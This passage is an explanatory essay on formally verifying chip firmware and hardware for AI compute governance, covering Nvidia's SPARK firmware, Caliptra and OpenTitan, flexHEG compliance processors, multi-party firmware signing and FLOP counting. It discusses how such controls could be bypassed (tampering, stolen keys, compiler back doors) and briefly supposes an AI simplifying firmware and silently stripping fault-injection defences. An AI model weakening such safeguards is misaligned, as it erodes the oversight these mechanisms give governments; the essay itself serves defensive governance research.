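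In *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link*, Moy (2021) recounts how Nvidia's own hackers attacked SPARK firmware. They instead found a vulnerability in the RISC-V instruction set and exploited it on an Nvidia chip with a physical attack. Moy, who works on SPARK at AdaCore, credits the proofs with forcing the hackers to look elsewhere. That seems fair, but the proofs assumed a sound instruction set, so the hackers could still break the chip the firmware ran on. Moy adds that the SPARK tool does not check timing or detect when a program runs out of memory.

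### The separation kernel

Nvidia also built a separation kernel, a small program that divides a core into partitions and keeps the programs in them apart. RISC-V International gives the example of a safety-certified program running next to an uncertified one. Ideally, a proof would show that a program in one partition cannot read or change another partition's memory except through channels the designers allow. For chip governance, a kernel with this proof would let a small verified monitor share a core with much larger unverified firmware, as seL4 did for the flight software on the Little Bird helicopter.

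It is less clear how much of this Nvidia has proved. Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025), a blog report on an Nvidia talk, states that the kernel is written in SPARK. AdaCore makes the narrower claim that Nvidia has "formally verified components" of an isolation kernel. Verifying components does not prove isolation, because one unverified routine that sets a memory boundary wrongly can break it. A treaty body should therefore ask Nvidia for the exact theorem and a list of the code it covers.

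### What a foreign buyer could check

AdaCore describes Nvidia's engineers showing proofs to customers and telling outside auditors not to look for certain errors. This works when the customer trusts Nvidia to have run the proof tool on the code it ships. A foreign government that doesn't trust Nvidia would need the source code, the contracts and the tool, and would also have to know that the chips run the compiled result.

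Nvidia publishes the source code of its open Linux driver modules, which run on the host computer. The GSP's firmware, however, reaches users as binary files, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. A buyer can hash such a file and check whether the chip accepts altered versions, but cannot rerun a SPARK proof on it. Nvidia says that its chips contain no back doors. The absence of run-time errors does not support this claim, because a carefully written back door would not cause any.

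A buyer could try to write its own proofs about the binary. Nvidia's hackers decompiled SPARK firmware, and AI can now prove properties of RISC-V machine code directly. But the buyer would need a model of Nvidia's custom additions to RISC-V, and would have to read the boot ROM out of the chip. It would be simpler for Nvidia to let inspectors rerun the proofs on its premises, compile the source themselves, and take away a hash of the resulting binary. The inspectors would probably want to bring their own computers so that they didn't have to trust Nvidia's.

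### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Two projects have published the design of a whole root of trust. The reason for doing so, according to *SYNFI* (2022), is that closed security chips force everyone who builds them into a product to trust the manufacturer. The paper also notes a drawback, which is that attackers can study an open design too.

Caliptra is a block that chip companies can build into their data-center processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded it and sit on its technical committee, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). Its specification covers GPUs. OpenTitan's Earl Grey is a separate security chip found in some Chromebooks.

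Caliptra and OpenTitan both start in stages, and each stage checks the next. Caliptra's ROM checks a signed list of firmware and then starts a small program called the First Mutable Code, which hands over to the Runtime. The Runtime answers more than 100 kinds of command from the rest of the chip. OpenTitan's ROM checks a second stage against the chip creator's keys, and that stage checks the owner's firmware and limits what it can access. This division between creator and owner is a useful precedent for governance, since a regulator might control one part of the firmware and the data center the rest.

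Signature checks show that the right party approved the code, but that party may have signed dozens of versions, and a proof is about one of them. Measured boot makes it possible to tell which version is running. Each stage computes a hash of the next before starting it. In the industry standard called DICE, which Caliptra follows, the chip combines this hash with a secret:

*s*<sub>1</sub> = *f*(*s*<sub>0</sub>, hash of the next stage)

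Here *s*<sub>0</sub> is a secret unique to the device and *f* is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>0</sub>. The next stage receives only *s*<sub>1</sub>, from which the chip derives its signing keys. Changing a single bit of the firmware changes the hash, and therefore the keys. An inspector who has rerun a proof can therefore compute the hash of the proved firmware and accept only reports from chips that measured the same hash.

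The code that does the measuring could be faulty. In 2021 Tao, Rastogi and colleagues published DICE\*, a formally verified implementation of DICE for a commercial microcontroller. They proved that it follows a formal version of the standard, makes no memory errors, and, under a model of which operations leak, does not reveal secrets through timing. The hardware still has to hide *s*<sub>0</sub> once the first stage has used it.

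VRASED, which De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues published in 2019, does something similar for remote attestation on very cheap microcontrollers. A small circuit next to the processor resets the device if any code except the attestation routine tries to read the key, or if anything interrupts that routine. The researchers used a model checker, a program that examines every state of a small design, to prove that the circuit enforces these rules, and they combined the circuit with verified cryptographic code. The proofs assume that the processor works as specified. They also cover memory only at the moment it is measured, so forbidden firmware that runs between two reports and then removes itself would go unnoticed.

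Neither DICE\* nor VRASED is a proof about Caliptra or OpenTitan. The strongest result for OpenTitan concerns its processor core, which *TitanCFI* (2024) identifies as Ibex. lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* describes a proof that, given equivalent inputs, Ibex and the formal RISC-V specification produce the same sequence of memory operations however long they run. Anyone can repeat the proof with free tools. It has caveats about how the core fetches instructions, and it applies only to chips that use one exact configuration of the core. The related proof for CHERIoT-Ibex came largely from Tom Melham and an undergraduate, Louis-Emile Ploix, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers lead significant advance in processor verification for CHERIoT-Ibex*.

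In an outside security review of Caliptra's firmware, NCC Group (2023) examined the ROM and both later stages. It found vulnerabilities and confirmed that the developers had fixed them, but found a new one while retesting. Announcements about Caliptra mention "verification", but chip designers use that word for any checking of a design, including simulation.

### Sixty-four findings by AI agents

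In *MJOLNIR* (November 2026), MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues used AI agents to search these open designs for flaws. The system examined 344 files, about 72,000 lines of code in all, from Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, an open firmware project for servers. One agent summarized each project, including deliberate oddities that could look like bugs. Others audited one file each, and a skeptical reviewer rejected weak findings. For each remaining finding, an agent tried to write a test that triggered the flaw in the project's own simulator or test programs, without changing the code under test.

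Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs. The number of separate bugs is lower, because the researchers scanned Caliptra's Runtime repeatedly and counted repeats. In three scans with one model, for example, 24 confirmed findings covered about 16 distinct issues. The count also includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only in combination with something else. Two maintainers who judged the same findings agreed only about half the time, mainly because one gave more weight to whether a flaw was exploitable by itself. They would have had to settle how much that matters before writing a specification.

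Five of the findings were in the top level of OpenTitan's hardware design, which connects the processor to the rest of the chip. A proof about Ibex covers only the processor core, so it could not have ruled out flaws in those connections. MacDonald and colleagues have withheld the details until the projects fix the bugs. This is sensible because nobody can patch a ROM or a circuit in a chip that has shipped.

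Scanning code for bugs is no substitute for proof, because a scan that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the code has no bugs. When the same model scanned the same code five times, 16 of the 25 issues it found turned up in only one scan. On a separate list of 34 known Caliptra bugs, the system found 10 with one model and 17 with a stronger one. One pass over Caliptra's Runtime cost only $8 to $180, depending on the model, so attackers can afford scans as easily as maintainers can.

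The study does not cover formal proofs, but it briefly describes each of the 34 known bugs. Judging from these descriptions, a proof would have had to establish the properties in the table to expose some of the most common kinds of bug.

| Kind of flaw | Known bugs | What a proof would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check of the caller's privileges | 5 | No privileged command runs for an unprivileged caller |
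| Secrets left in memory | 4 | No copy of a secret remains after the code has finished with it |
| Data can change between check and use | 3 | The chip uses the same data that it checked, even if another component writes to shared memory |
| Unusable key or blank stored hash accepted | 3 | The chip rejects all-zero and otherwise invalid values |

Hardly any of the 34 bugs are run-time errors that SPARK excludes by default. The clearest exception is an address calculation that could overflow. Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, whose compiler prevents most memory errors, so the bugs that remain are mostly logic errors. Xu's 70% is therefore best read as a comparison with C. If Nvidia's SPARK firmware resembles Caliptra's in this respect, the absence of run-time errors would not rule out most of the flaws that would matter for a governance mechanism.

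Functional proofs would do much better. The proof of a single theorem about privileges, covering all of the Runtime's commands, would have failed at each of the five missing checks. But somebody has to list the privileged commands, and the proof would not catch a missing check on a command left off that list. A model in which only one program can write to memory would miss the errors in the third row. Proofs of functional correctness usually don't cover leftover secrets.

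Ordinary formal proofs also don't cover OpenTitan's defenses against physical interference. OpenTitan's second boot stage stores "true" and "false" as the numbers 0x739 and 0x1d4, so that one flipped bit cannot turn one into the other. It also repeats some checks immediately. In an ordinary formal model, bits never flip, so a proof would still succeed if the firmware used 1 and 0 and left out the repeated checks. An AI that simplifies firmware and then re-proves it could remove both protections without any warning from the proof checker.

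### Flaws in the instruction set itself

lowRISC points out that a core proved to match RISC-V inherits every security property of RISC-V. It also inherits every flaw, such as the one that Nvidia's hackers found. The instruction set therefore needs its own proofs, and the largest so far are about CHERI.

CHERI extends an instruction set with a new kind of pointer, called a capability. An ordinary pointer is a number, and a program that computes the wrong number can read memory it should not access. A capability also carries the limits of the region that the program may access, and the hardware checks those limits whenever the program uses the capability. A hidden one-bit tag marks genuine capabilities, and the hardware clears the tag if a program overwrites a capability with ordinary data. Programs can shrink the region a capability covers but never enlarge it. *How to secure unique ecosystem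 shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (Zabrocki, 2025) lists CHERI-like models among the protections Nvidia is exploring for its RISC-V cores.

Arm built an experimental CHERI processor called Morello. Researchers from Cambridge, Edinburgh and Arm proved that no code running on its instruction set, however malicious, can gain access beyond the capabilities it could reach at the start. The guarantee lasts until control passes to another security domain, for example when the program calls the operating system. According to the team's account on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the instruction set's 62,000 lines of specification became 210,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Two people did the main proof in about 24 person-months, after a similar amount of preparation. They found three errors in Arm's specification that would have broken the guarantee, and Arm corrected them before it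 made the chip.

The theorem is about the instruction set, and the team considered it beyond the state of the art to prove that Morello's hardware implements that instruction set. CHERIoT-Ibex is small enough to have such a proof, but it implements a different version of CHERI, so the Morello theorem does not apply to it. A governance processor would need both proofs for the same design.

### One theorem for program and processor

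In *Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021), Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues at MIT joined the two kinds of proof to verify a device that switches a light on or off when it receives a network packet. They proved that the program behaves correctly on any processor that follows a certain definition of the instructions, and that their processor follows that definition. Together, these proofs give a single theorem that the processor running this program switches the light only when it should.

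Nobody has to trust the definition of the instructions, because it does not appear in that theorem. If the definition contained a mistake, such as the wrong result for a subtraction, the processor proof would fail unless the hardware made the same mistake, in which case the program proof would already account for it. This matters to two rival governments because the definition is one of the longest texts their experts would otherwise have to read. In 2024 Erbsen and other colleagues verified a garage-door opener that obeys only cryptographically authenticated commands, which is close to what a licensed chip does. This proof went only as far as the machine code.

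Both theorems describe what a device does, but neither rules out leaking a key through timing. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) extended the method to such leaks. The equal-timing proofs for cryptographic code are based on a rule called constant-time programming, which also keeps secrets out of instructions whose duration varies. Programmers can be wrong about which instructions those are. For example, HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library from which both DICE\* and VRASED take code, assumes that multiplication always takes the same time, but on some ARM processors it does not.

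Granite brings the processor into the proof. Let *E*(*p*, *s*) be the list of events that the rule says may affect timing when program *p* runs with secret *s*, and let *T*(*p*, *s*) be everything that an observer can see on the processor's external wires, clock cycle by clock cycle. Without interrupts and other unpredictable events, the theorem has this form for every program *p*:

if *E*(*p*, *s*) = *E*(*p*, *s*′) for all secrets *s*, *s*′, then *T*(*p*, *s*) = *T*(*p*, *s*′) for all secrets *s*, *s*′

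If the program keeps to the rule, the processor adds no timing leak of its own, including kinds that nobody has thought of yet.

Interrupts make this harder, because a specification normally lets the processor choose when to respond to one. A malicious or careless design could respond at once if a bit of the key is 1, and a little later if it is 0. The specification permits both, so an ordinary correctness proof would accept the design even though it leaks the key. Lau and colleagues require that such choices depend only on public information. They proved this for a processor with branch prediction and interrupts, then combined the result with a verified check of constant-time code and a program for the cipher Salsa20 to get a single theorem about the program and the hardware design.

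The verified processor has a minimal instruction set, runs one thread, cannot change its own program and uses a single clock. The theorem does not cover power consumption or physical access. A GPU has many cores and several clocks, so no comparable proof is in sight for a whole accelerator. But a small processor that only checks licenses and signs reports could work within all of these restrictions.

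## The flexHEG proposal: a compliance processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would put a compliance processor next to an AI accelerator and seal both in an enclosure. The processor would monitor the data entering and leaving the accelerator, check the work against a set of rules, and then either sign statements about it or block it. It would do more than check licenses, and its rules would keep changing after installation. Proofs about such a device would therefore have to address firmware that nobody has written yet.

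### From a memo to a roadmap

The idea came from David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, set two requirements. There must be no workable way to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. The people who set the rules must also be able to change them without new hardware. Governments could then do without chip registries, location tracking and human inspections. The memo's target was convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

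In an interim report published the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) were confident that some version of flexHEG was feasible, but not that it could be secure enough at an acceptable price. A team was also building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, as a starting point for other researchers. It was not designed to meet all the security requirements.

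Three reports commissioned by ARIA and published in April 2025 were less ambitious. In the overview, Petrie and colleagues wrote that the original vision of bug-free software and perfect tamper protection was probably infeasible for the first generations. Malicious intent is not visible on a chip. Nobody could justify complete trust in an enclosure before it had been widely used, so inspectors would have to examine devices occasionally, which would require a registry of owners and locations. Enforcement became optional, and a device might only verify claims that its owner chooses to make. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers what states might do with such devices.

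### How the parts work together

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the most detailed design. Its guarantee processor has a reliable clock, a random number generator, secure boot with rollback protection, and storage for months of logs. Ideally it would also be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors (the units that do the arithmetic) on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it could recompute a random sample of results. The simple processors that have complete proofs are far slower than that, so it would probably be better to split the job. A small verified core would hold the keys, accept updates and control the blocking, while a faster, unverified part did the recomputing. An error in the faster part could still give the core a wrong result about a workload, but it could not leak the keys.

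To guard against back doors, Petrie and Aarne suggest buying processors from three manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and taking a majority vote. This would outvote one dishonest manufacturer. It would not help against a bug in the firmware, because all three processors would produce the same wrong answer.

All data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through the interlock, which lets designers treat the accelerator as a black box. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the interlock in the network interface controller (NIC), which connects accelerators to the rest of the data center. Modern NICs already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and Amazon replaces Nvidia's NICs with its own. However, a fast NIC carries about 100 gigabytes a second, while an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighboring GPUs over NVLink, and that traffic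 never reaches the NIC. An interlock in the NIC would therefore monitor only the data entering and leaving a group of linked GPUs, and the enclosure would have to surround the whole group. A proof that the interlock blocks forbidden data would assume that the data has no other route, and somebody has to check that assumption for every port on the board, including debugging ports.

A large training run is spread over thousands of accelerators, and each may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The guarantee processors therefore need secure links to each other. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, the owner first declares which devices will send data to which. Each guarantee processor gets its recipients' public keys from a local table or from an outside authority that also approves the connection. It then picks a random session key, encrypts a copy for each recipient, and uses the key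 to encrypt everything it sends.

Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. The drawback is that a single compromised recipient can forge messages from that sender, since the cipher, AES-GCM, uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. AES-GCM also needs a fresh number, called a nonce, for every message. If a sender repeats a nonce under the same key, an attacker may learn enough to forge messages. This makes a good proof target:

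no two messages ever use the same pair (session key, nonce)

A counter that goes up by one with each message meets this requirement until a power cut resets it to zero. The proof would succeed only if the device also picks a new session key at every start or stores the counter where a power cut can't reset it.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its memory about 11%. They guess that a cost increase of 1–2% is tolerable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level political support.

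Licensing makes owners install new rules. If a device only reports compliance, its owner can decide when to update it, because each report identifies the rules it was checked against. For devices that enforce rules, Petrie and Aarne add a minimum firmware version to each license. The guarantee processor stops the accelerator if it has gone too long without a license, or if its firmware is older than the license allows. With three-month licenses, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licenses are more work for data centers that are cut off from the internet, though a data diode, which lets data flow in but not out, could deliver them automatically.

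### Four routes, and what they would cost

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to get these functions onto accelerators.

| Route | What changes | Whose help it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | New circuits on the chip or its board | The chip designer | Slow, and useless for existing chips |
| Retrofitted hardware | An added or replaced part, such as the NIC | Data center operators and often the chip designer | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
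| Firmware | New code on processors already in the device | A manufacturer, who has to sign the code | Depends on the chip's existing physical security |
| Software | A program on the host computer, with attestation from its processor | Hardly anyone's | The owner can run other software instead |

Integrated hardware is the most secure route, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ordinary accelerators in frontier AI. Designers would need 1 to 4 years to add it to all leading accelerators, and the older chips would remain useful for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The second figure assumes that the stock of chips keeps growing at its past rate, and slower growth would keep older chips useful for longer. If a manufacturer started serious work in December 2026, the changeover would be complete between summer 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne's goal was large-scale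 deployment by 2027, which integrated hardware could not have met even if work had started in April 2025. They thought retrofits or firmware could be ready in 2 to 4 years if integration went smoothly, so any agreement reached this decade would probably have to use those.

Their roadmap for an outside team has a budget of $10 million to $100 million and four projects: a tamper-evident enclosure (2–10 person-years), the guarantee processor (12–44), a system for logging what accelerators compute (about 24), and automatic rule checks (at least 14). The total is between 52 and 92 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. IFP, a think tank in Washington, wants a three-year public program of about $30 million. It would end with a prototype at level 5 or 6 of the nine-level technology readiness scale, whereas the target in the 2024 memo was level 7.

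The philanthropic funding offered has been closer to the bottom of that range. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round only for flexHEG research, funded by Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. Longterm Wiki lists a 2024 grant of $500,000 from Tallinn to a company called Saturn Data for prototypes. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for chip mechanisms of all kinds. It also mentioned a possible seed grant of the same size for an organization that would produce working flexHEGs in two to three years. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mentioned in April 2025 measured an accelerator's power use from outside, which is much less than the proposed interlock in a sealed box would do.

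### What the owner and the authority can each rely on

In the February 2025 talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) defined the concept by its requirements, using three standard information security terms. Confidentiality means that nobody else can read your data, integrity that nobody can alter it, and availability that nobody can stop you from computing. The owner must be able to rely on confidentiality and integrity no matter what firmware the device later receives. The authority controls only availability. It can prevent certain computations even if the owner has secret help from a foreign government.

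The owner also gets some protection on availability, because the authority may restrict it only under policies it has disclosed, though these can include confidential test material. The authority may not have a hidden way to shut down a data center. Everything has to work on an isolated machine. Dalrymple wants policies that can change as often as every ten minutes, in case of an AI emergency, and updates that can permanently rule out certain future policies.

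The confidentiality requirement can be written as a statement about pairs of runs, like the one for equal timing:

for every firmware *u* that the device could ever accept, and all owner's data *d*, *d*′: out(*u*, *d*) = out(*u*, *d*′)

Here "out" means anything that leaves the device without the owner's permission. The proof is difficult because it must cover every firmware. One solution is a permanent base layer that controls all the ports, so that updated firmware can send nothing without the owner's permission. The proof would then need to cover only the base layer.

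Even so, controlling availability can leak information. Suppose a policy stops the accelerator whenever the training data contains DNA sequences. Anyone who sees the data center's power use drop may learn something about the data. The base layer cannot prevent this without giving up enforcement. This is a good reason to insist on public policies, which at least let the owner work out in advance what a stop would reveal.

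Petrie and colleagues doubted that early devices could restrict their own future updates. Someone would have to define "back door" and "phoning home" precisely, in a language general enough to express rules nobody has thought of yet. The base layer would have to be right from the start because nobody could patch it. And those in power might choose not to restrict themselves. Proofs that are easy to produce help only with getting the base layer right.

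Dalrymple is very optimistic about software security in general. He argues that if attackers and defenders are both as capable as possible, "the defender just wins", and cites DARPA's HACMS program. He reasons that a software attacker can only send inputs, and a proof can cover every input, so extra skill doesn't help the attacker. The remaining obstacle is the large amount of labor needed for tasks such as verifying Nvidia's drivers on top of seL4, and AI is reducing that labor.

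However, a proof protects the defender only against attacks that its model includes. The proofs about Nvidia's SPARK firmware, for example, did not cover the instruction set, which was flawed. A defender can extend the proof to the instruction set, and then to timing, but has to think of each first.

Dalrymple is less sure about defending against physical attacks, where nobody can list every possible input. An attacker can drill, heat or irradiate the device. He still thinks a defense is possible in principle. Every volume has a surface and signals weaken with distance, so designers could try to list all the ways in and out and cover them with sensors and noise generators. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. Longview Philanthropy also doubts that any mechanism would stop a state that tampers openly, and focuses on adversaries who are afraid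 of getting caught.

### What proof adds to open source and audits

The 2024 interim report hardly mentions formal verification. It says in a footnote on flaws in the secure processor that formal verification "may be useful here", and lists it in a table with red-teaming and bug bounties as a way to find flaws. Petrie and colleagues relied mainly on publishing the whole design so that anyone could audit it. The 2025 roadmap also calls for red-teaming and audits of the guarantee processor, but not for proofs.

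However, publishing a design does not ensure that people inspect it thoroughly. The 2025 overview suggests Caliptra and OpenTitan as starting points for the guarantee processor. Both had been public for years when AI agents found dozens of new security bugs in them and a related project.

Audits also go out of date. If the firmware changes every three months, auditors from every participating state have to read each new version, and the chips may stop if the auditors don't finish in time. If the firmware is formally verified, an AI can adapt the old proof to the new code, and each state can run its own checker. People have to read the specification again only if it has changed. This is probably the biggest advantage of proof for flexHEG, because flexHEG is designed to let its rules change.

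Proof is also valuable for code that nobody can replace. This includes the base layer and a fallback that Petrie and Aarne discuss as protection against excessive rules. The fallback is a permanently approved firmware version with one simple restriction, such as a maximum number of chips working together, and the owner could always return to it. But if it had a security flaw, a cheater could return to it and refuse any repair.

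### Proving the rule for updates

If one party could sign updates alone, it could impose any rules it liked. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that a device accept new firmware only with signatures from *k* of *n* authorized parties, and they give about 20 lines of code for the check. The device stores a list of authorized names and their public keys. The code hashes the firmware and goes through the submitted signatures, skipping any whose name is not on the list or has already been counted. If a signature is valid under the key stored for that name, the code adds the name to a set *V*, and it accepts the firmware as soon as *V* has *k* members.

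The theorem to prove is:

accepted(*f*) → at least *k* distinct authorized names have valid signatures on the hash of *f*

The proof relies on every name in *V* being authorized and having a valid signature throughout the loop. This is true at the start because *V* is empty. It stays true because skipping a signature leaves *V* unchanged, and the code adds a name only after checking both conditions. *V* is a set, so its size is the number of distinct names. The code accepts only when that size is at least *k*, so the theorem holds for any number of signatures in any order.

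Code that rejects everything would also satisfy the theorem, so developers should prove a second theorem, that the device accepts firmware whenever *k* authorized names have submitted valid signatures. This would catch a plausible mistake in which a programmer marks each name as seen before checking its signature. The first theorem would still hold, but an attacker could block a good update by placing an invalid signature under the same name before each valid one. Petrie and Aarne's code avoids this mistake.

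Both theorems are about names, and the list could contain the same key under more than one. Suppose five states share control and *k* is 3. If three names on the list have the same key, whoever holds it can approve updates alone, even by submitting one signature three times under different names. The specification could easily require distinct keys, but one state could still hold three different keys through front organizations, and no proof about the code would reveal that.

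Updates can change the list and the value of *k*, so a mistake in one update affects all later ones. With *k* = 0, the code would accept any firmware with a single valid signature, and with *k* greater than *n*, it would never accept another update. The specification should also require that every update leaves *k* between 1 and *n*. This requirement would not stop three of the five states from voting the other two off the list, unless the base layer forbids that.

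The choice of *k* is a compromise between abuse and deadlock, because *k* parties can impose an update and *n* − *k* + 1 can block one. With *n* = 5 and *k* = 4, any two states can block an update, and if licenses follow the same rule, those two can eventually stop every chip. Two rivals who both insist on a veto need a different rule, such as requiring signatures from both of them and one of the other three states.

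Old firmware is another gap, because its signatures never expire. The minimum version in the license closes this gap if the device reads the version number from the signed file. If the parties sign a test version for a laboratory, any data center can also install it unless the signed file names the devices it is for.

The interim report lists stolen keys as an open question. Suppose each of five keys has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year. With a single signer, the annual risk is 5%, while the chance that at least three of the five are stolen is about 0.1%. But this assumes that the thefts are independent. If all five states keep their keys in the same model of security device, one flaw could expose them all. Coercion also leaves no trace, because a signature made under threat is as valid as any other.

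Finally, the theorem does not require anyone to publish the update. Three states could secretly sign a special version for one data center, which would violate Dalrymple's rule about disclosed policies. Petrie and Aarne note that proving a party signed something is easy, but proving it did not would take evidence from every device that holds its key. It may be simpler to have devices accept only firmware whose hash appears in a public log.

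### From published source to signed binary

Auditors read the source code, but the parties sign the binary compiled from it. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues point out that owners could compile the firmware themselves. This is a useful check on the signed binary only if it produces exactly the same file, since one different byte gives a completely different hash. Compilers and build tools often introduce differences by inserting the date or folder names, or by processing files in a varying order.

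A reproducible build removes these differences. The developers publish the exact version of every tool and fix the dates and file order, so anyone who follows the instructions gets an identical binary. Each of the five states can then compile the source on its own computers and sign the binary only if its hash matches the hashes the other states got. A mismatch would expose a back door that a developer had put into the binary but not the source.

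The hashes will match even if the compiler inserts a back door whenever it compiles the update check, because all five states will get the same bad binary. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this attack in 1984. A proof about the machine code, like those for the 123 libraries, rules out any back door that would violate the properties the theorem covers. The states would then only need to confirm that the binary they are signing has the same hash as the one in the proof. They would still want a reproducible build, because their experts will prefer to read source code when looking for problems that the specification missed.

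### If someone can forge signatures

The theorem about *k* signatures holds even if anyone can produce valid signatures, so it does not by itself show that *k* parties approved an update. That conclusion also requires the assumption that nobody can sign without the private key. Nobody has proved this assumption for any signature scheme in practical use, so it belongs to the trusted base.

The RSA scheme, for example, is secure only if nobody can factor a certain large number. In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit RSA challenge number, and 1,024-bit keys have long been considered too short. Factoring takes a lot of computing power, and the organizations that flexHEG is supposed to constrain have more of it than almost anyone else.

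Longer keys are much safer against known methods. By the usual formula for the best published factoring method, a 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number takes roughly 200 billion times as much. The formula would not apply to a new method. A company that found one might tell only its own government and keep the details secret. That could be responsible, but it would be awkward for a treaty because one side would know about a weakness that the other did not.

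Quantum computers are the better-known threat. A large enough one could break RSA and the common elliptic-curve signatures with an algorithm known since the 1990s. Post-quantum schemes rely on problems for which nobody knows a fast quantum method. The most conservative of them need only a hash function. In the simplest version, which signs one bit, the signer picks two random secrets and publishes their hashes as the public key. To sign a 0 the signer reveals one secret, and to sign a 1 the other. Anyone can check the revealed secret against its hash, but a forger would have to work out the unrevealed secret from its hash. Each key works only once, so practical schemes combine many of them. Their signatures are thousands of bytes long instead of about 64, but the extra size hardly matters for a firmware update.

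Petrie and Aarne want quantum-resistant signatures because AI might speed up progress in quantum computing. Dalrymple wants every device to include the hardware for them because the device may need it within its lifetime. Also, nobody can change a boot ROM. A device could switch to a new signature scheme through an update, but only while the old signatures are still secure. Once someone can forge them, the device can't tell a forged update from a genuine one.

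The encrypted links need protection even sooner. A forged signature is useful only while devices accept that kind of signature, but a spy can record encrypted session keys today, decrypt them in ten years, and then read any model weights that crossed the link.

New cryptographic schemes can fail too. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum encryption, in about an hour on a single processor core. A cautious designer would therefore have each party sign every update under two unrelated schemes and count its approval only if both signatures are valid, so that a forger would have to break both schemes. The proof of the update rule would barely change, since only the definition of a valid signature would be different.

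## Monitoring code that counts computation

One of the simplest rules that states could jointly put in a device's firmware is a limit on the computation used to train a model. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG devices could combine their records and sign a claim that training a model took less than a certain number of floating-point operations (FLOP), without revealing the exact figure. These operations are the additions and multiplications that make up most of an accelerator's work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that the US government required developers to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations from October 2023 until January 2025.

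A regulator could estimate the number of operations by multiplying chips by hours from the owner's accounts. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner could claim to use 80% of a data center for inference (running finished models for users) while all of it trains one model. Or the owner could split a large run into smaller ones and report each as a separate model. They therefore propose that the devices count operations themselves and send the count along with the data.

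### Counting without counting twice

Each accelerator starts with a power cycle, which clears its memory. Its interlock, the component that all its data has to pass through, then picks a new session ID and sets the count for that session to zero. The interlock keeps a log with one line for each source, giving a session ID and an operation count. It raises the count on its own line as its accelerator works. Before it sends data to another accelerator, it sends its whole log. The receiving interlock adds any sources missing from its own log, and for each source already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

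A single running total would be simpler, but it would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. B would report a total of 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With one line per source, the count comes out right:

| Event | Log at A | Log at B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
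| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

A's log now adds up to 3,000. Chips that train a model together exchange results at every step, so a running total would soon be far too high.

Petrie and Aarne allow 16 bytes for each session ID and 12 for each count, so a log with a million sources takes up about 30 MB. A network link that carries 100 gigabytes a second can send that in 0.3 milliseconds. An eight-byte count would save space, but a chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would overflow it in about five hours, and the count would restart from zero.

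### The statement to prove

The log is a form of vector clock, a method from the 1980s for working out which events in a network could have influenced which others. Let *L*<sub>*j*</sub>(*i*) be the line for source *i* in the log at accelerator *j*. Let *D*<sub>*j*</sub>(*i*) be the number of operations *i* had performed when it last sent anything that has since reached *j*, directly or through other accelerators. For *j* itself, *D*<sub>*j*</sub>(*j*) is everything it has done so far. The invariant is

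*L*<sub>*j*</sub>(*i*) = *D*<sub>*j*</sub>(*i*) for all *i* and *j*

Both sides of the invariant start at zero. When an accelerator computes, both sides of its own line rise by the same amount. When *k* sends data to *j*, *D*<sub>*j*</sub>(*i*) becomes the higher of its old value and the value at *k* when it sent the data, and the interlock updates *L*<sub>*j*</sub>(*i*) in the same way. The invariant therefore holds after any number of messages, even if some arrive late or twice. So the sum of the lines in *j*'s log is the number of operations that could have contributed to the data at *j*, which is what a certificate about a model needs.

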